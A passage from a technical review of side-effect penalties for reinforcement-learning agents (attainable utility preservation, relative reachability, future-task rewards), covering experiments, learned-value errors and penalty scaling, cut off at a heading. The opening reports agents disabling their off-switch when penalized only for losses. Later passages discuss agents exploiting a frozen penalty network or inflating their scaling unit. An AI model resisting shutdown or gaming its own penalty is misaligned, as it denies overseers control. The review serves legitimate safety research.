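An agent with a simulator can compare outcomes over longer stretches of inaction. If the agent disables the switch and then idles until step nine, the agent is still on and can collect another 11. If it idles for all nine steps, it is off and can collect nothing, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 11. Turner and colleagues knew of no clear way to capture such delayed effects without a model.

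Longer comparisons, however, can penalize an agent for damage it plans to prevent. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner discussed an agent that opens a door to leave a house. The wind will then break a vase unless the agent shuts the door. If the agent simulates opening the door and then idling, it incurs a penalty for the broken vase even if it plans to shut the door. When it does shut the door, it can incur a second penalty for saving the vase.

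The model-free agent did leave the switch alone when λ was above 1, but only because finishing the level was no longer worthwhile. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. With λ above 1, the penalty for losing that ability exceeds the reward of 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid being switched off.

A planner that counted only losses also disabled the switch, since staying on doesn't reduce its ability to achieve any goal. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes a separate test in which agents also disabled the switch when penalized only for decreases, but not when penalized for any difference.

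### The discount factor and incomplete learning

The discount factor γ affects both what the penalty measures and how hard it is to learn. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward once, when the agent reaches a certain square. If a move puts the agent one step farther from that square than doing nothing would, the goal's value falls by a fraction 1 − γ. This is a 10% loss when γ is 0.9, so even ordinary movement is heavily penalized, but only a 0.4% loss when γ is 0.996. Permanently blocking the square removes all of the goal's value in both cases, so a high γ separates lasting losses from brief detours.

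But a high γ also makes the Q-values depend on rewards further in the future, and the agent needs more experience to estimate them. Turner and colleagues found that performance was best with γ at about 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1.

Learning while acting can also produce bad behavior that doesn't follow from the formula. In an early run of the sushi level with a strict penalty, the agent interfered with the sushi. Turner was fairly sure that online learning had caused this, because planning agents with the same penalty weight behaved well when they used the learned auxiliary values.

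Incomplete learning can also hide a fault. The documentation for the project's code, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, includes a larger version of the sushi level. An agent with a starting-state baseline should interfere there, but its auxiliary values did not converge within 4,000 episodes, so the interference did not appear. A tester who stopped at that point could have concluded that this baseline was safe.

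*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the error in the auxiliary values by calculating them directly from the rules of each world. It used the box level again, along with a level containing a pacing human. The agent still learned its own policy by Q-learning. After ten steps, the researchers revealed a new objective and scored the agent on the reward it had already collected for that objective and how much more it could collect. In both levels, the AUP agent did much better than an unpenalized one on the held-out objectives and slightly worse on their inverses. This supports the formula when its auxiliary values are correct. But they can be calculated this way only in tiny worlds, and the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy an agent loses by learning them.

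### SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that most early work on side effects took place in simple gridworlds where an agent can store its values in a table. SafeLife is a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creates and destroys cells, and can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching it. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced the benchmark and called for more research before anyone applied AUP to large, changing worlds.

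Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), took up that problem. SafeLife has billions of states, so a random reward for each state would be hopeless to learn. They built a simpler auxiliary goal and trained the agent in three phases:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random and collected images of the game. The researchers used these to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each image to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward.
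2. For 1 million steps, they trained a neural network to estimate Q-values for that reward.
3. For 3.9 million steps, they froze this network and trained a new agent on the penalized task, while raising λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

The formula in this study has no scale term, which avoids dividing by a number near zero. Increasing λ gradually gives the agent time to learn its task. According to the appendix of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, an agent that faces a large penalty too early does nothing.

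The learned values also differ from those in the formula because they depend on how good the auxiliary policy is. The formula uses the value of pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible, but the researchers adapted PPO, a common training algorithm whose value estimates describe how well the current policy will do. If the auxiliary policy is poor, its values can fail to reflect abilities that a better policy would have and that an action might destroy.

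Freezing the network stops the penalty from shifting during the main phase. But the agent now learns its task with a separate network, so it could learn to exploit errors in the frozen network that computes the penalty. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer raised the related question of whether longer training could lead the agent to overfit the single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects. The main experiments stopped after 5 or 6 million steps, so they don't settle this question.

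### Results in SafeLife

The tasks rewarded agents for building gray patterns or removing red cells. Green cells earned nothing, and the side-effect score measured how far their final arrangement differed from the one that would have arisen naturally. Disturbing one green pattern added about 4 to the score. The comparison was with PPO trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
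|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO |
| Build patterns near cells that spawn at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

Turner and colleagues chose their settings on the first task and reused them on the other three, so the results on those three aren't due to separate tuning. But they evaluated the agents in the same environments they had trained them in. The gains also varied with the set of environments. In a later set of runs on the first task, the same default settings left about half of PPO's side effects instead of 28%.

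A simpler penalty, which applied to every cell that differed from the starting state, was better at preventing side effects when the world was otherwise static. But the agent earned less reward with it, and usually none in the task with random spawning. AUP was more flexible because it only lightly penalized changes that the agent could undo, such as moving a crate.

If the agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the states' optimal values for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ). With the study's γ of 0.97, this limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo and about 8.8 for one that takes ten, while the largest possible difference is about 33. The limit holds only for correct optimal values, so a badly trained network can produce a large penalty for moving a crate that the agent could easily put back.

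### What the learned values missed

AUP performed worse when the agent had to learn from more environments. With eight environments, its side-effect score was 2.19, compared with 4.25 for PPO. When every episode took place in a new environment, the scores were 3.93 and 5.04, so AUP's reduction in side effects relative to PPO shrank from 48% to 22%. AUP's task reward also fell, from 30.9 to 26.1, while PPO's rose slightly. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single number can't represent so many environments, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy and the penalty less meaningful. Compressing each image to 16 numbers restored the task reward but didn't reduce side effects further.

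Adding auxiliary goals gave a stranger result. In theory, more goals should cover more kinds of harm.

| Auxiliary goals | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With four goals, the agent lost most of its reward and caused nearly as many side effects as PPO. With eight, it caused fewer side effects but hardly did the task. In the earlier gridworlds, extra goals had reduced side effects without hurting performance, and the box level needed about five of them. Turner and colleagues were surprised by the difference and called for better ways to interpret the learned Q-values.

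"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" offers a plausible explanation for why one goal can be enough. Destroying a pattern may lower the agent's prospects for many goals at once, so a penalty based on any one of them would reflect the damage. But the paper also suggests that the penalty sometimes helps training, since AUP agents learned some tasks faster than PPO agents did. If so, some of the improvement may have little to do with measuring impact. A NeurIPS reviewer made a similar point about the experiments with larger codes, arguing that the results can't separate the effect of code size from that of poor estimates because those auxiliary values were also harder to learn.

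The method has known limitations. The penalty shapes the agent's final policy, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training. The auxiliary values may also miss distant effects. With γ at 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value, so if a robot wrecks something on the far side of a factory, what it can achieve nearby may barely change. The method can also miss small harms if the autoencoder discards the detail that would reveal them.

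Outside a game, the first phase of training, in which the agent explores at random, would be dangerous. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in realistic settings, and noted that the agent may have no clear way to do nothing in such settings. Designers could train the auxiliary values in a simulator, but the penalty would then miss whatever the simulator leaves out.

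Turner told AXRP that auxiliary goals should have the same format as the task reward and be learnable from a reasonable amount of experience. This is sensible, but a goal that is easy to learn doesn't necessarily depend on the things people want to protect, and the goals that would reveal a rare or subtle harm may be the hardest to learn.

### Later work

There is little evidence from other complex environments. A public code project, *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, adapts the SafeLife method to Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games, but its documentation reports no results. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) describe AUP's need to compute optimal Q-values for auxiliary goals as a key limitation, and replace those values with scores from any source the designers choose.

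## How relative reachability depends on what the agent has explored

Relative reachability treats every state as one that somebody might later want, so it doesn't need a list of auxiliary goals. It penalizes the agent for states that have become harder to reach. The reference model therefore has to contain the routes between states. In the main experiments, the agent found those routes by exploring, so the penalty depended on where it had been.

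### Reachability and the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, define how reachable a state y is from a state x by the number of steps N that the agent needs to get there:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᴺ ]

If y is three steps away and γ is 0.99, R is about 0.97. If the agent can never get to y, R is 0. In the undiscounted version, where distance doesn't matter, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. In a world without chance events, R is either 1 or 0.

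Let c be the agent's current state, b the baseline state and n the number of states. The penalty is the average reachability lost relative to the baseline:

penalty = (1/n) · Σ max( R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0 )

The sum runs over all states y. (This is the value-difference formula with one goal for each state.)

Unreachability, a simpler measure, considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate its limitation with two vases, which have four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking the first vase makes the first and third of these states unreachable, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 0.5. Breaking the second vase makes one more state unreachable and raises the penalty to 0.75. Unreachability is already at its maximum of 1 after the first vase breaks, so it gives the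 agent no reason to avoid breaking the second.

### Two models in one penalty

The first version of the paper computed every penalty with full knowledge of the gridworld. In the 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues used two models. The agent learned R from its own moves, so the routes came from its own model. A perfect simulator, supplied by the designer, gave the outcomes of doing nothing and hence the baseline state b.

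The agent's table starts with the assumption that no state leads to any other, so R(x; x) is 1 and every other entry is 0. When the agent moves from s to s′, it makes a shortest-path update for every state x that leads to s and every state y that it can reach from s′:

R(x; y) ← max( R(x; y), R(x; s) · γ · R(s′; y) )

One observation can fill in many entries in the table. Suppose the agent knows a four-step route from the kitchen to the hall and a two-step route from the porch to the garden. If it then steps from the hall to the porch, the table gains a seven-step route from the kitchen to the garden, although the agent has never made that trip.

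If the world is deterministic and its rules don't change, every route in the table is real, so the learned values are never too high. They can be too low, and the effect on the penalty depends on where the gaps are. Let m_b be the average reachability that the table is missing from the baseline state, and m_c the average it is missing from the current state. Then:

true penalty − m_b ≤ learned penalty ≤ true penalty + m_c

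Unknown routes from the baseline hide real losses, and unknown routes from the current state create false ones.

A perfect simulator of inaction doesn't fill the gaps in the agent's table of routes. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts that if the agent had done nothing, a door would have opened by now and given access to ten rooms. If the agent has never been through that door, its table has no routes into the rooms, so permanently shutting them off adds almost nothing to the penalty.

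Unlike AUP with learned Q-values, the method never penalizes an action that leaves the world exactly as it would otherwise have been, because b and c are then the same state. This holds however poor the table is.

### An example with four states

Suppose a vase is intact in states A and B and broken in states C and D. The agent moves from A to C, and would have stayed in A if it had done nothing. Reachability is undiscounted, and each row of the table adds one discovery to those above it.

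| Latest discovery | Known to be reachable from A | Known to be reachable from C | Counted as lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leads to C | A, C | C | A | 0.25 |
| A and B connect | A, B, C | C | A, B | 0.5 |
| A leads directly to D | A, B, C, D | C | A, B, D | 0.75 |
| C leads to D | A, B, C, D | C, D | A, B | 0.5 |

The last penalty is correct, because breaking the vase makes only the two states with an intact vase unreachable. At first the penalty is too low, because the agent hasn't discovered B and so can't count it as lost. Later it is too high, because the agent knows how to get to D from A but not from C, and so wrongly counts D as lost.

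These differences can change what the agent does. If breaking the vase gains it 0.4 in task reward and λ is 1, the move is worth 0.15 under the first estimate and −0.1 under the true value, so an agent that has explored too little breaks the vase.

The penalty also depends on the order in which the agent discovers routes. If the agent had found the route from C to D before the direct one from A, the update would have added D to both lists at once, and the penalty would have stayed at 0.5. Averaging only over the states found so far doesn't remove the problem, because the four penalties would then be 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.5.

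Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still learning about its environment would incur no penalty for making states it doesn't know about unreachable, so side effects would still happen during training. The method can also penalize the agent for losing states it can still reach. When an agent that knows one room well steps into a new one, its table has no route back yet, so the penalty treats everything in the old room as lost until the agent has walked back once. This discourages the agent from leaving places it knows.

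### The gridworld experiments

The main experiments used the sushi belt, the vase on a belt, and the box that an agent can push irreversibly into a corner. The agents used Q-learning. Their rate of random exploration fell to zero over 9,000 episodes and stayed there for another 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues used 20 random seeds and searched for the best weight for each penalty in each environment. They scored the agents with a performance measure that the agents couldn't observe.

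According to *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarizes the results, the choice of baseline had these effects on relative reachability:

| Environment | Starting-state baseline | Never-acted baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the sushi off the belt | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase on belt | Saves the vase | Puts it back if reachability is discounted | Saves the vase |
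| Box | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner |

Discounting matters for the vase because an agent can always break it later. Without discounting, saving the vase doesn't reduce reachability, so there is no penalty to offset. With discounting, the agent incurs a small penalty because the broken-vase states now take a few more steps to reach, and it can avoid this penalty by putting the vase back.

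The unreachability measure failed in the box environment with every baseline. After pushing the box in any direction, the agent is on the wrong side to push it back, so it can't restore the starting position. The measure therefore penalizes a box in the corner and a box touching no walls equally.

Learning the routes did not visibly worsen the results here. In the first version of the paper, where the agent had full knowledge of the environment, undiscounted relative reachability also passed all three tests with the never-acted baseline and failed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline. But these worlds are so small that an agent can try nearly everything in 9,000 episodes. The scores measure behavior after that exploration, so they are little evidence of how an agent would behave with a half-empty table, and they don't count the vases the agent broke while filling it.

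The search over penalty weights also made the tests easier, because it used the hidden performance measure. That measure counts the side effects the penalty is supposed to prevent, and designers don't have one like it outside a test. Some evidence suggests that the weight needn't be exact. In the first version's box environment, the shortcut earned only 2 points more than the safe route's 43, and any weight from 0.05 to 2 made the agent take the safe route. That range comes from one environment and a penalty computed with full knowledge. Overman and Bayati, who list relative reachability among the forerunners of their method, adjust the weight while the system runs and prove limits on how often the system violates a constraint.

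### Chance events and large worlds

The shortest-path update assumes that a move that worked once will always work. Suppose an agent has one chance to glue a broken vase together, with a 1% probability of success, and a failed attempt ruins the pieces. The true reachability of an intact vase is 0.01. If the agent succeeds on an early try, the table records the reachability as 1, and later failures don't lower it. From then on, the agent calculates no loss of reachability from breaking the vase, at least without discounting.

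This assumption also limited the experiments themselves. Krakovna and colleagues couldn't test the stepwise baseline in the off-switch environment, because the assumption fails there.

The size of the table is a more obvious obstacle, because it needs an entry for every pair of states. A room with 30 objects that can each be whole or broken has about a billion states, even if nothing moves, and so about a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact method isn't practical beyond gridworlds, and suggest using a set of representative states that the agent knows. That would make the penalty computable, but somebody or something would have to choose the set.

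Relative reachability can also be defined to give credit for getting close to a state. In a deterministic world without discounting, the credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the target state and the nearest state the agent can permanently maintain. Putting a vase back slightly out of place, at a distance of 0.1, would earn about 0.9. The credit depends on how designers measure distance. If they compare camera images, a hairline crack in the vase could add less distance than a change in the lighting.

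### The future-tasks version

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive a very similar measure from a different starting point. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, so they reward the agent for its ability to complete an unknown future task. Each possible task is to reach some goal state, and all goal states are equally likely.

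Rewarding this ability alone would give the agent a reason to take the sushi from the customer, since some future tasks might involve sushi. To prevent this, the method imagines a reference agent that starts the future task from the baseline state. The real agent earns the future reward only once both have reached the goal. If they need N and N′ steps, the value of the task is:

V = E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

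If γ is 0.95 and a goal is six steps from the reference agent, the task is worth 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, at the baseline. If the real agent is ten steps away, the task is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the real agent is only four steps away, it has to wait for the reference agent and still gets 0.74, so it gains nothing from being closer. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline world, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi, and the real agent has no reason to save it.

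In a deterministic world, V falls short of its baseline value by max(γ^N′ − γ^N, 0), which is the loss that relative reachability measures. The agent can't affect a baseline in which it never acted, so the two methods create the same incentives.

The future-tasks version runs its baseline from the beginning of the episode rather than from the latest step. Krakovna and colleagues chose this because of the open-door case that Turner also discussed. Once the door is open, a stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by going back to shut the door. In a baseline that runs from the beginning, the agent never opened the door and the vase is still whole. However, this choice brings back the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest removing it through the task reward, by rewarding every state in which the vase is intact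 instead of the act of lifting it off.

### How much the future-tasks agent learns

In these experiments the agent learned the baseline as well as the routes. It sampled the results of doing nothing from its own experience, and assumed that the state would stay the same wherever it hadn't yet tried doing nothing. This assumption is wrong on a moving belt, so until the agent has tried doing nothing there, its baseline has the same fault as a starting-state baseline. In the small test worlds, though, the results were similar to those with an exact model of inaction.

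Krakovna and colleagues compared an exact implementation with one in which a neural network estimates the value of reaching any goal from any state. The table shows how many times per episode, on average, the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect. The vase here stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the coin worlds, the agent can collect coins faster by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from.

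| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

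The exact agents trained for 50,000 episodes in the simpler worlds and a million in the two-coin world, and they ended with the same policies that a planner would compute for their auxiliary rewards. With three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, so only the network could be used. It prevented about two-thirds of the side effects there, which is useful but much worse than the results in the smaller worlds. The network agents also had a lower discount factor and were allowed to lose up to 10% of the task reward, so errors in the network may not explain the whole difference.

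The agent's exploration determined which states the network could train on. The training goals came from a store of 100 states that the agent had encountered. Each time the agent encountered a state outside the store, that state had a 1% chance of replacing one already there. The network therefore trained least on rare states. A state the agent had encountered only five times had about a 5% chance of ever having been a training goal, though the network might still estimate its reachability correctly from similar states.

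One improvement is that Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight without a hidden safety score. They used the highest weight they tried that still let the agent do its task, and designers can check whether it does the task from the task reward alone.

Both methods measure the agent's own abilities. *Be Considerate* (2021) relates the future-task reward to measures that also count what other agents can do. The difference matters when people have options that the agent lacks. A cleaning robot that can't play the piano may be unable to reach any state with music, in which case wrecking the piano doesn't make those states any less reachable for the robot.

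### The need for a warm-up

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that relative reachability, future tasks and AUP all need a warm-up period before they work. They argue that neither a test environment nor the real world is a safe place for it. They offer no experiments, but the four-state example supports their objection, since its penalty was lowest when the agent knew least.

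They also object that the methods require the agent to observe the full state of the world, and that errors accumulate when predicting the results of inaction. The second problem is worst for the future-tasks version, whose baseline runs from the start. An agent that learns its baseline from experience still has this problem, because it has to chain together many remembered steps, any of which may be wrong.

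### Krakovna's view of the limits

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Krakovna was confident that a good impact measure would involve the options open to the agent, but much less confident about the baseline. Doing nothing is easy to define in a gridworld but hard elsewhere. She had stopped favoring the stepwise baseline because of the open-door case, but she wasn't satisfied with the alternative, a world in which the agent never acted, because if the agent runs continuously, that world grows steadily less like the present and less relevant to it.

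She also regarded chance events as unsolved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere when the person comes, and shouldn't break the vase when nobody does, so its effects should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion. Averaging over both cases gives the wrong answer in each. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the simulator's random seed so that the same chance events occur in the agent's run and the baseline, but this can't be done in the real world, which has no seed.

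Krakovna wanted state descriptions to be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. If a state included the position of every air molecule, the agent could never return to an earlier state. She hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features while working, such as whether a vase is red or green, and that designers could then define the penalty over those features. She hadn't tried this. With this approach, the agent's own model would define the states as well as the routes between them, so the penalty could miss a distinction the robot never needed for its chores.

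She knew of no basic tests in more realistic settings, such as a simulated room with vases that the agent can only partly see. Her main worry about her own research was that it could give designers a false sense of security. They might see a penalty work in tests and leave out other safeguards that would have been more useful.

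## How the penalty changes as the agent's model improves

If an agent computes the penalty with its own model and keeps learning, the penalty can change even after it has passed its tests. The same action in the same world can receive a different penalty because the agent's predictions have changed. Model refinement is any change that lets a model make distinctions or predictions it could not make before. In 2023, Naiff and Goel knew of little research on how refinement affects impact measures. They rated the problem as important as the choice of a baseline or a deviation measure.

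### Four causes of change

Suppose the robot in the vase example is considering the shortcut. The auxiliary goal is still worth 10 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. Only the robot's model changes.

| Cause | What the robot learns | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly predicted effect | Its footsteps shake the shelf, so the chance of breakage is 0.4, not 0.02 | 0.2 | 4 |
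| Newly discovered option | It could mend a broken vase well enough to be worth 7 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Effect found harmless | The shelf has a raised edge, so the vase can't fall | 4 | 0 |
| New concept | The vase is a cheap copy, which the goal may or may not cover | 4 | 4 or 0 |

One might expect the penalty to grow as the agent's foresight improves, because the agent would predict effects it previously missed. This matches Armstrong and Levinstein's point that poor foresight keeps the penalty small.

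New options can raise or lower the penalty, just as newly discovered routes made relative reachability rise and then fall. Suppose only one of two codes opens a safe, and entering the wrong one locks it for good. The contents are worth 10 to an auxiliary goal. A robot that doesn't know the code has an even chance of opening the safe, so access to it is worth 5, and cementing it shut has a penalty of 5. Once the robot learns the code, the penalty for cementing it shut rises to 10. If the robot then finds identical contents in an open drawer, the penalty falls to 0.

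### Why finer predictions raise the average penalty

Although these causes change the penalty in different directions, there is one consistent pattern. Suppose a robot can pull an unlabelled lever in a greenhouse. The plants are worth 10 to an auxiliary goal if the robot does nothing. The lever either waters them, which raises their value to 20, or drains the tank, which lowers it to 0. The robot thinks the two are equally likely, so the expected value after pulling the lever is 10, the same as if it did nothing, and the penalty is 0.

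The robot then studies the wiring and learns what the lever does. If the lever drains the tank, the plants lose 10, and if it waters them, they gain 10. AUP counts gains and losses alike, so the penalty is 10 in both cases. Relative reachability uses a truncated difference, which counts only losses, so the penalty would be 10 if the lever drains the tank and 0 if it waters the plants, or 5 on average.

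The general result needs only a few symbols. For one source of value, let D be the difference that the old model predicts, measured as the value at the baseline minus the value after the action. A loss is then positive. The new model separates several cases, where case k has probability pₖ and difference dₖ. Suppose the new predictions are consistent with the old average:

D = Σ pₖ · dₖ

The old penalty is f(D). If f is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, Jensen's inequality gives:

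Σ pₖ · f(dₖ) ≥ f( Σ pₖ · dₖ ) = f(D)

The left side is the penalty averaged over what the agent might learn. It is never smaller than the old penalty.

For the truncated difference, max(d, 0), this follows without the general theorem. Since max(d, 0) is always at least d and at least 0, its average is at least D and at least 0, and therefore at least max(D, 0). The absolute value is the sum of two truncated differences, one for losses and one for gains, so the result holds for it too. It also holds for a sum over many goals, as long as the weights are fixed and nonnegative.

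The size of the increase depends on how much the old average cancelled. Let G be the expected loss and H the expected gain, each averaged over all the cases. Then:

- With the absolute value, the average penalty rises by 2 · min(G, H).
- With the truncated difference, it rises by min(G, H).

For the lever, G and H are both 5, which gives the increases of 10 and 5. If an action can only do harm, H is 0 and the average doesn't rise. For example, a robot might estimate a 0.3 chance of breakage, then learn whether the shelf is firm (no chance of breakage) or loose (a 0.6 chance). If firm and loose are equally likely, its penalty goes from 3 to either 0 or 6, which still averages 3.

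Turner argues that an agent never expects its model to change in a particular direction. This is true of the agent's predictions, but this result shows that it need not be true of the penalty. Before the robot studies the wiring, it expects no net change in its forecast for the plants, but under AUP it can be certain that the penalty for pulling the lever will rise from 0 to 10. This is compatible with dynamic consistency, which only compares evaluations based on the same observations.

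Dividing an action into smaller steps has a similar effect. Turner points out that, by the triangle inequality, this can increase his penalty but never reduce it. Suppose a robot carries a crate through a doorway, and an auxiliary goal's value drops from 10 to 4 while the crate is in the way. If the whole trip counts as one action, the value is 10 before and after, so the penalty is 0. If entering and leaving the doorway count as separate actions, each has a penalty of 6, for a total of 12.

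### Limits of the result

The inequality assumes that the old model was right on average about the cases it failed to separate. A model that was wrong about them can make the penalty too high or too low. If the robot was sure that the lever would drain the tank, and then learns that the lever isn't connected to anything, its penalty falls from 10 to 0. If it was sure that the lever was disconnected, learning that it drains the tank could raise the penalty from 0 to 10. The inequality doesn't predict which mistake an agent will make more often. Naiff and Goel suggest studying the question in toy worlds where agents have imperfect models.

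The assumption can also fail when the old model was well calibrated, because an agent that knows more can choose better actions for its auxiliary goals. In the safe example, cementing the safe shut had a penalty of 5 before the robot learned the code. Afterwards the penalty was 10 whichever code was right, so the new penalties don't average to the old one.

The effect of a better model also depends on whether the penalty applies f before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. A penalty that applies f first, as the undetectability measure does, would already be 10 for the lever before the robot studied the wiring, and learning which outcome to expect wouldn't raise it.

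Finally, the inequality compares penalties for the same action, but a better-informed agent may choose a different one. Suppose that pulling the lever earns 1, walking to a labelled switch that leaves the plants alone earns 0.8, and λ is 0.5. The robot pulls the lever while the penalty for doing so is 0. Once a better model raises that penalty to 10, pulling the lever is worth 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, so the robot uses the switch. The robot incurs no penalty under either model, but the plants are safer under the better one.

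Knowledge can also make an agent less cautious without making it more dangerous. With a breakage chance of 0.3, the vase robot takes the detour and earns 0.8. If it can tell a firm shelf from a loose one, it takes the shortcut when the shelf is firm, earning 1, and the detour when the shelf is loose. It then earns 0.9 on average and breaks nothing.

### Rescaling by a small reference act

Turner's 2018 version of AUP has a way of keeping penalties to scale. Designers build a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. At every step, the agent computes the penalty for sending the signal, which Turner calls the impact unit. It then divides its other penalties by this unit:

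scaled penalty = penalty / (N × impact unit)

The task utility lies between 0 and 1, so an action with a scaled penalty above 1 is never worth taking. N therefore works as a budget, measured in paperclip-sized impacts.

The unit should help when a better model makes everything look more impactful. Suppose a refinement doubles a plan's penalty from 5 to 10 and the unit from 1 to 2. If the agent divides by the new unit, the ratio stays at 5, so the refinement doesn't affect the choice. (Turner's own penalties lie between 0 and 1, but only the ratio matters here.)

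But Turner doesn't let the unit rise. The agent uses the smallest nonzero unit it has ever computed, so the paperclip's impact sets an upper limit on the unit. With N at 8, this gives:

| | Plan's penalty | Unit used | Ratio | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.625 |
| After, with a fresh unit | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.625 |
| After, with the smallest unit so far | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |

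If the plan has a task utility of 0.9, it is worth 0.275 before the refinement. Under Turner's rule, it is worth −0.35 afterwards, so the agent drops a plan it would previously have carried out.

Turner wanted the rule of keeping the smallest unit to stop odd beliefs, such as beliefs about shutdown, from separating the unit from the penalties it scales. Suppose the agent discovers that the paperclip device drains a battery that many other machines share. This doubles the unit. Switching to the new unit would halve every other scaled penalty, even though those actions are no safer. Under the rule, the agent keeps the smaller unit, so those penalties don't change.

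A fresh unit also corrects only for changes that affect the plan and the paperclip by the same factor. When the robot studies the greenhouse lever, the penalty for pulling it rises from 0 to 10, but the impact of a paperclip stays the same, so the ratio of the penalty to the paperclip's impact rises by the full amount under either rule.

The drawback of Turner's rule is that one early underestimate keeps affecting the penalty. Suppose the true unit is 1, but the agent estimates it at 0.1 on its first day. Even if every later estimate is correct, the agent still divides by 0.1, so the plan with a penalty of 5 has a scaled penalty of 6.25 instead of 0.625. An estimate of exactly zero would do less damage than a tiny positive one. Turner has the agent do nothing while the unit is zero, but the agent then ignores that zero, whereas it would keep using a tiny positive estimate.

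Ordinary noise has a similar effect. If the true unit is 1 and the agent's estimates are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the smallest of n independent estimates averages 0.5 + 1/(n + 1). This average is 0.6 after 9 estimates and 0.51 after 99, so the scaled penalties nearly double even though the agent has learned nothing. Turner's suggestion to take the smallest unit from 50 similar small acts would make the penalties grow faster.

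To stop the agent from inflating the unit deliberately, Turner adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action the agent expects to raise it. If actions raise the unit about as often as they lower it, this penalty forbids about half of all actions.

These errors all favor caution, but designers may overcorrect. If they respond to an idle agent by raising N from 8 to 80, and someone later removes the faulty estimate of 0.1, the agent has ten times the intended budget. The 2019 version of AUP avoids a lasting minimum by recomputing its scale in every state. Turner and colleagues also mention using the penalty of a mild action as the scale instead. Both scales behave like a fresh unit, so they adjust when the agent's estimates all grow together, but they also allow the scale to rise by mistake.

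### Penalties carried forward

The scaled penalty applies to future plans, so an agent could exceed its budget by making a new plan after each failure. In Turner's example, each press of a button has a scaled penalty of 0.1 and may bring a task utility of 0.5. The agent never plans more than five presses, because the penalties would outweigh the gain. But if the first presses don't work, it can make a new plan and keep pressing.

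Turner's solution is to subtract the penalties for past actions from every plan that involves acting, but not from a plan to do nothing. The total resets to zero at the end of each epoch, a long period that Turner suggests could last a century.

A penalty rule needs to handle the case where the agent learns that it misjudged its past impact. Suppose the agent has pressed the button three times, recording a penalty of 0.1 each time, and then learns that the penalty for each press should have been 0.3. It is now considering an unrelated plan with a task utility of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.2.

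| Treatment of past penalties | Past total | Value of the new plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original records | 0.3 | 0.3 | Go ahead |
| Recompute them with the new model | 0.9 | −0.3 | Do nothing |

Turner's definition allows both treatments. Keeping the records fits the idea that foreseeable impact is what a model predicts before the agent acts, but an agent that did most of its damage while it knew little still has most of its budget left. Recomputing enforces the budget, but it could also stop the agent from repairing the damage. A repair with a task utility of 0.5 can't outweigh a past total of 0.9, so the agent wouldn't make it.

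Overestimates can persist in the same way. If the agent took a harmless action that it wrongly thought had a penalty of 0.9, and the designers keep the original records, nearly all of its budget stays used up until the epoch ends.

### When the concepts change

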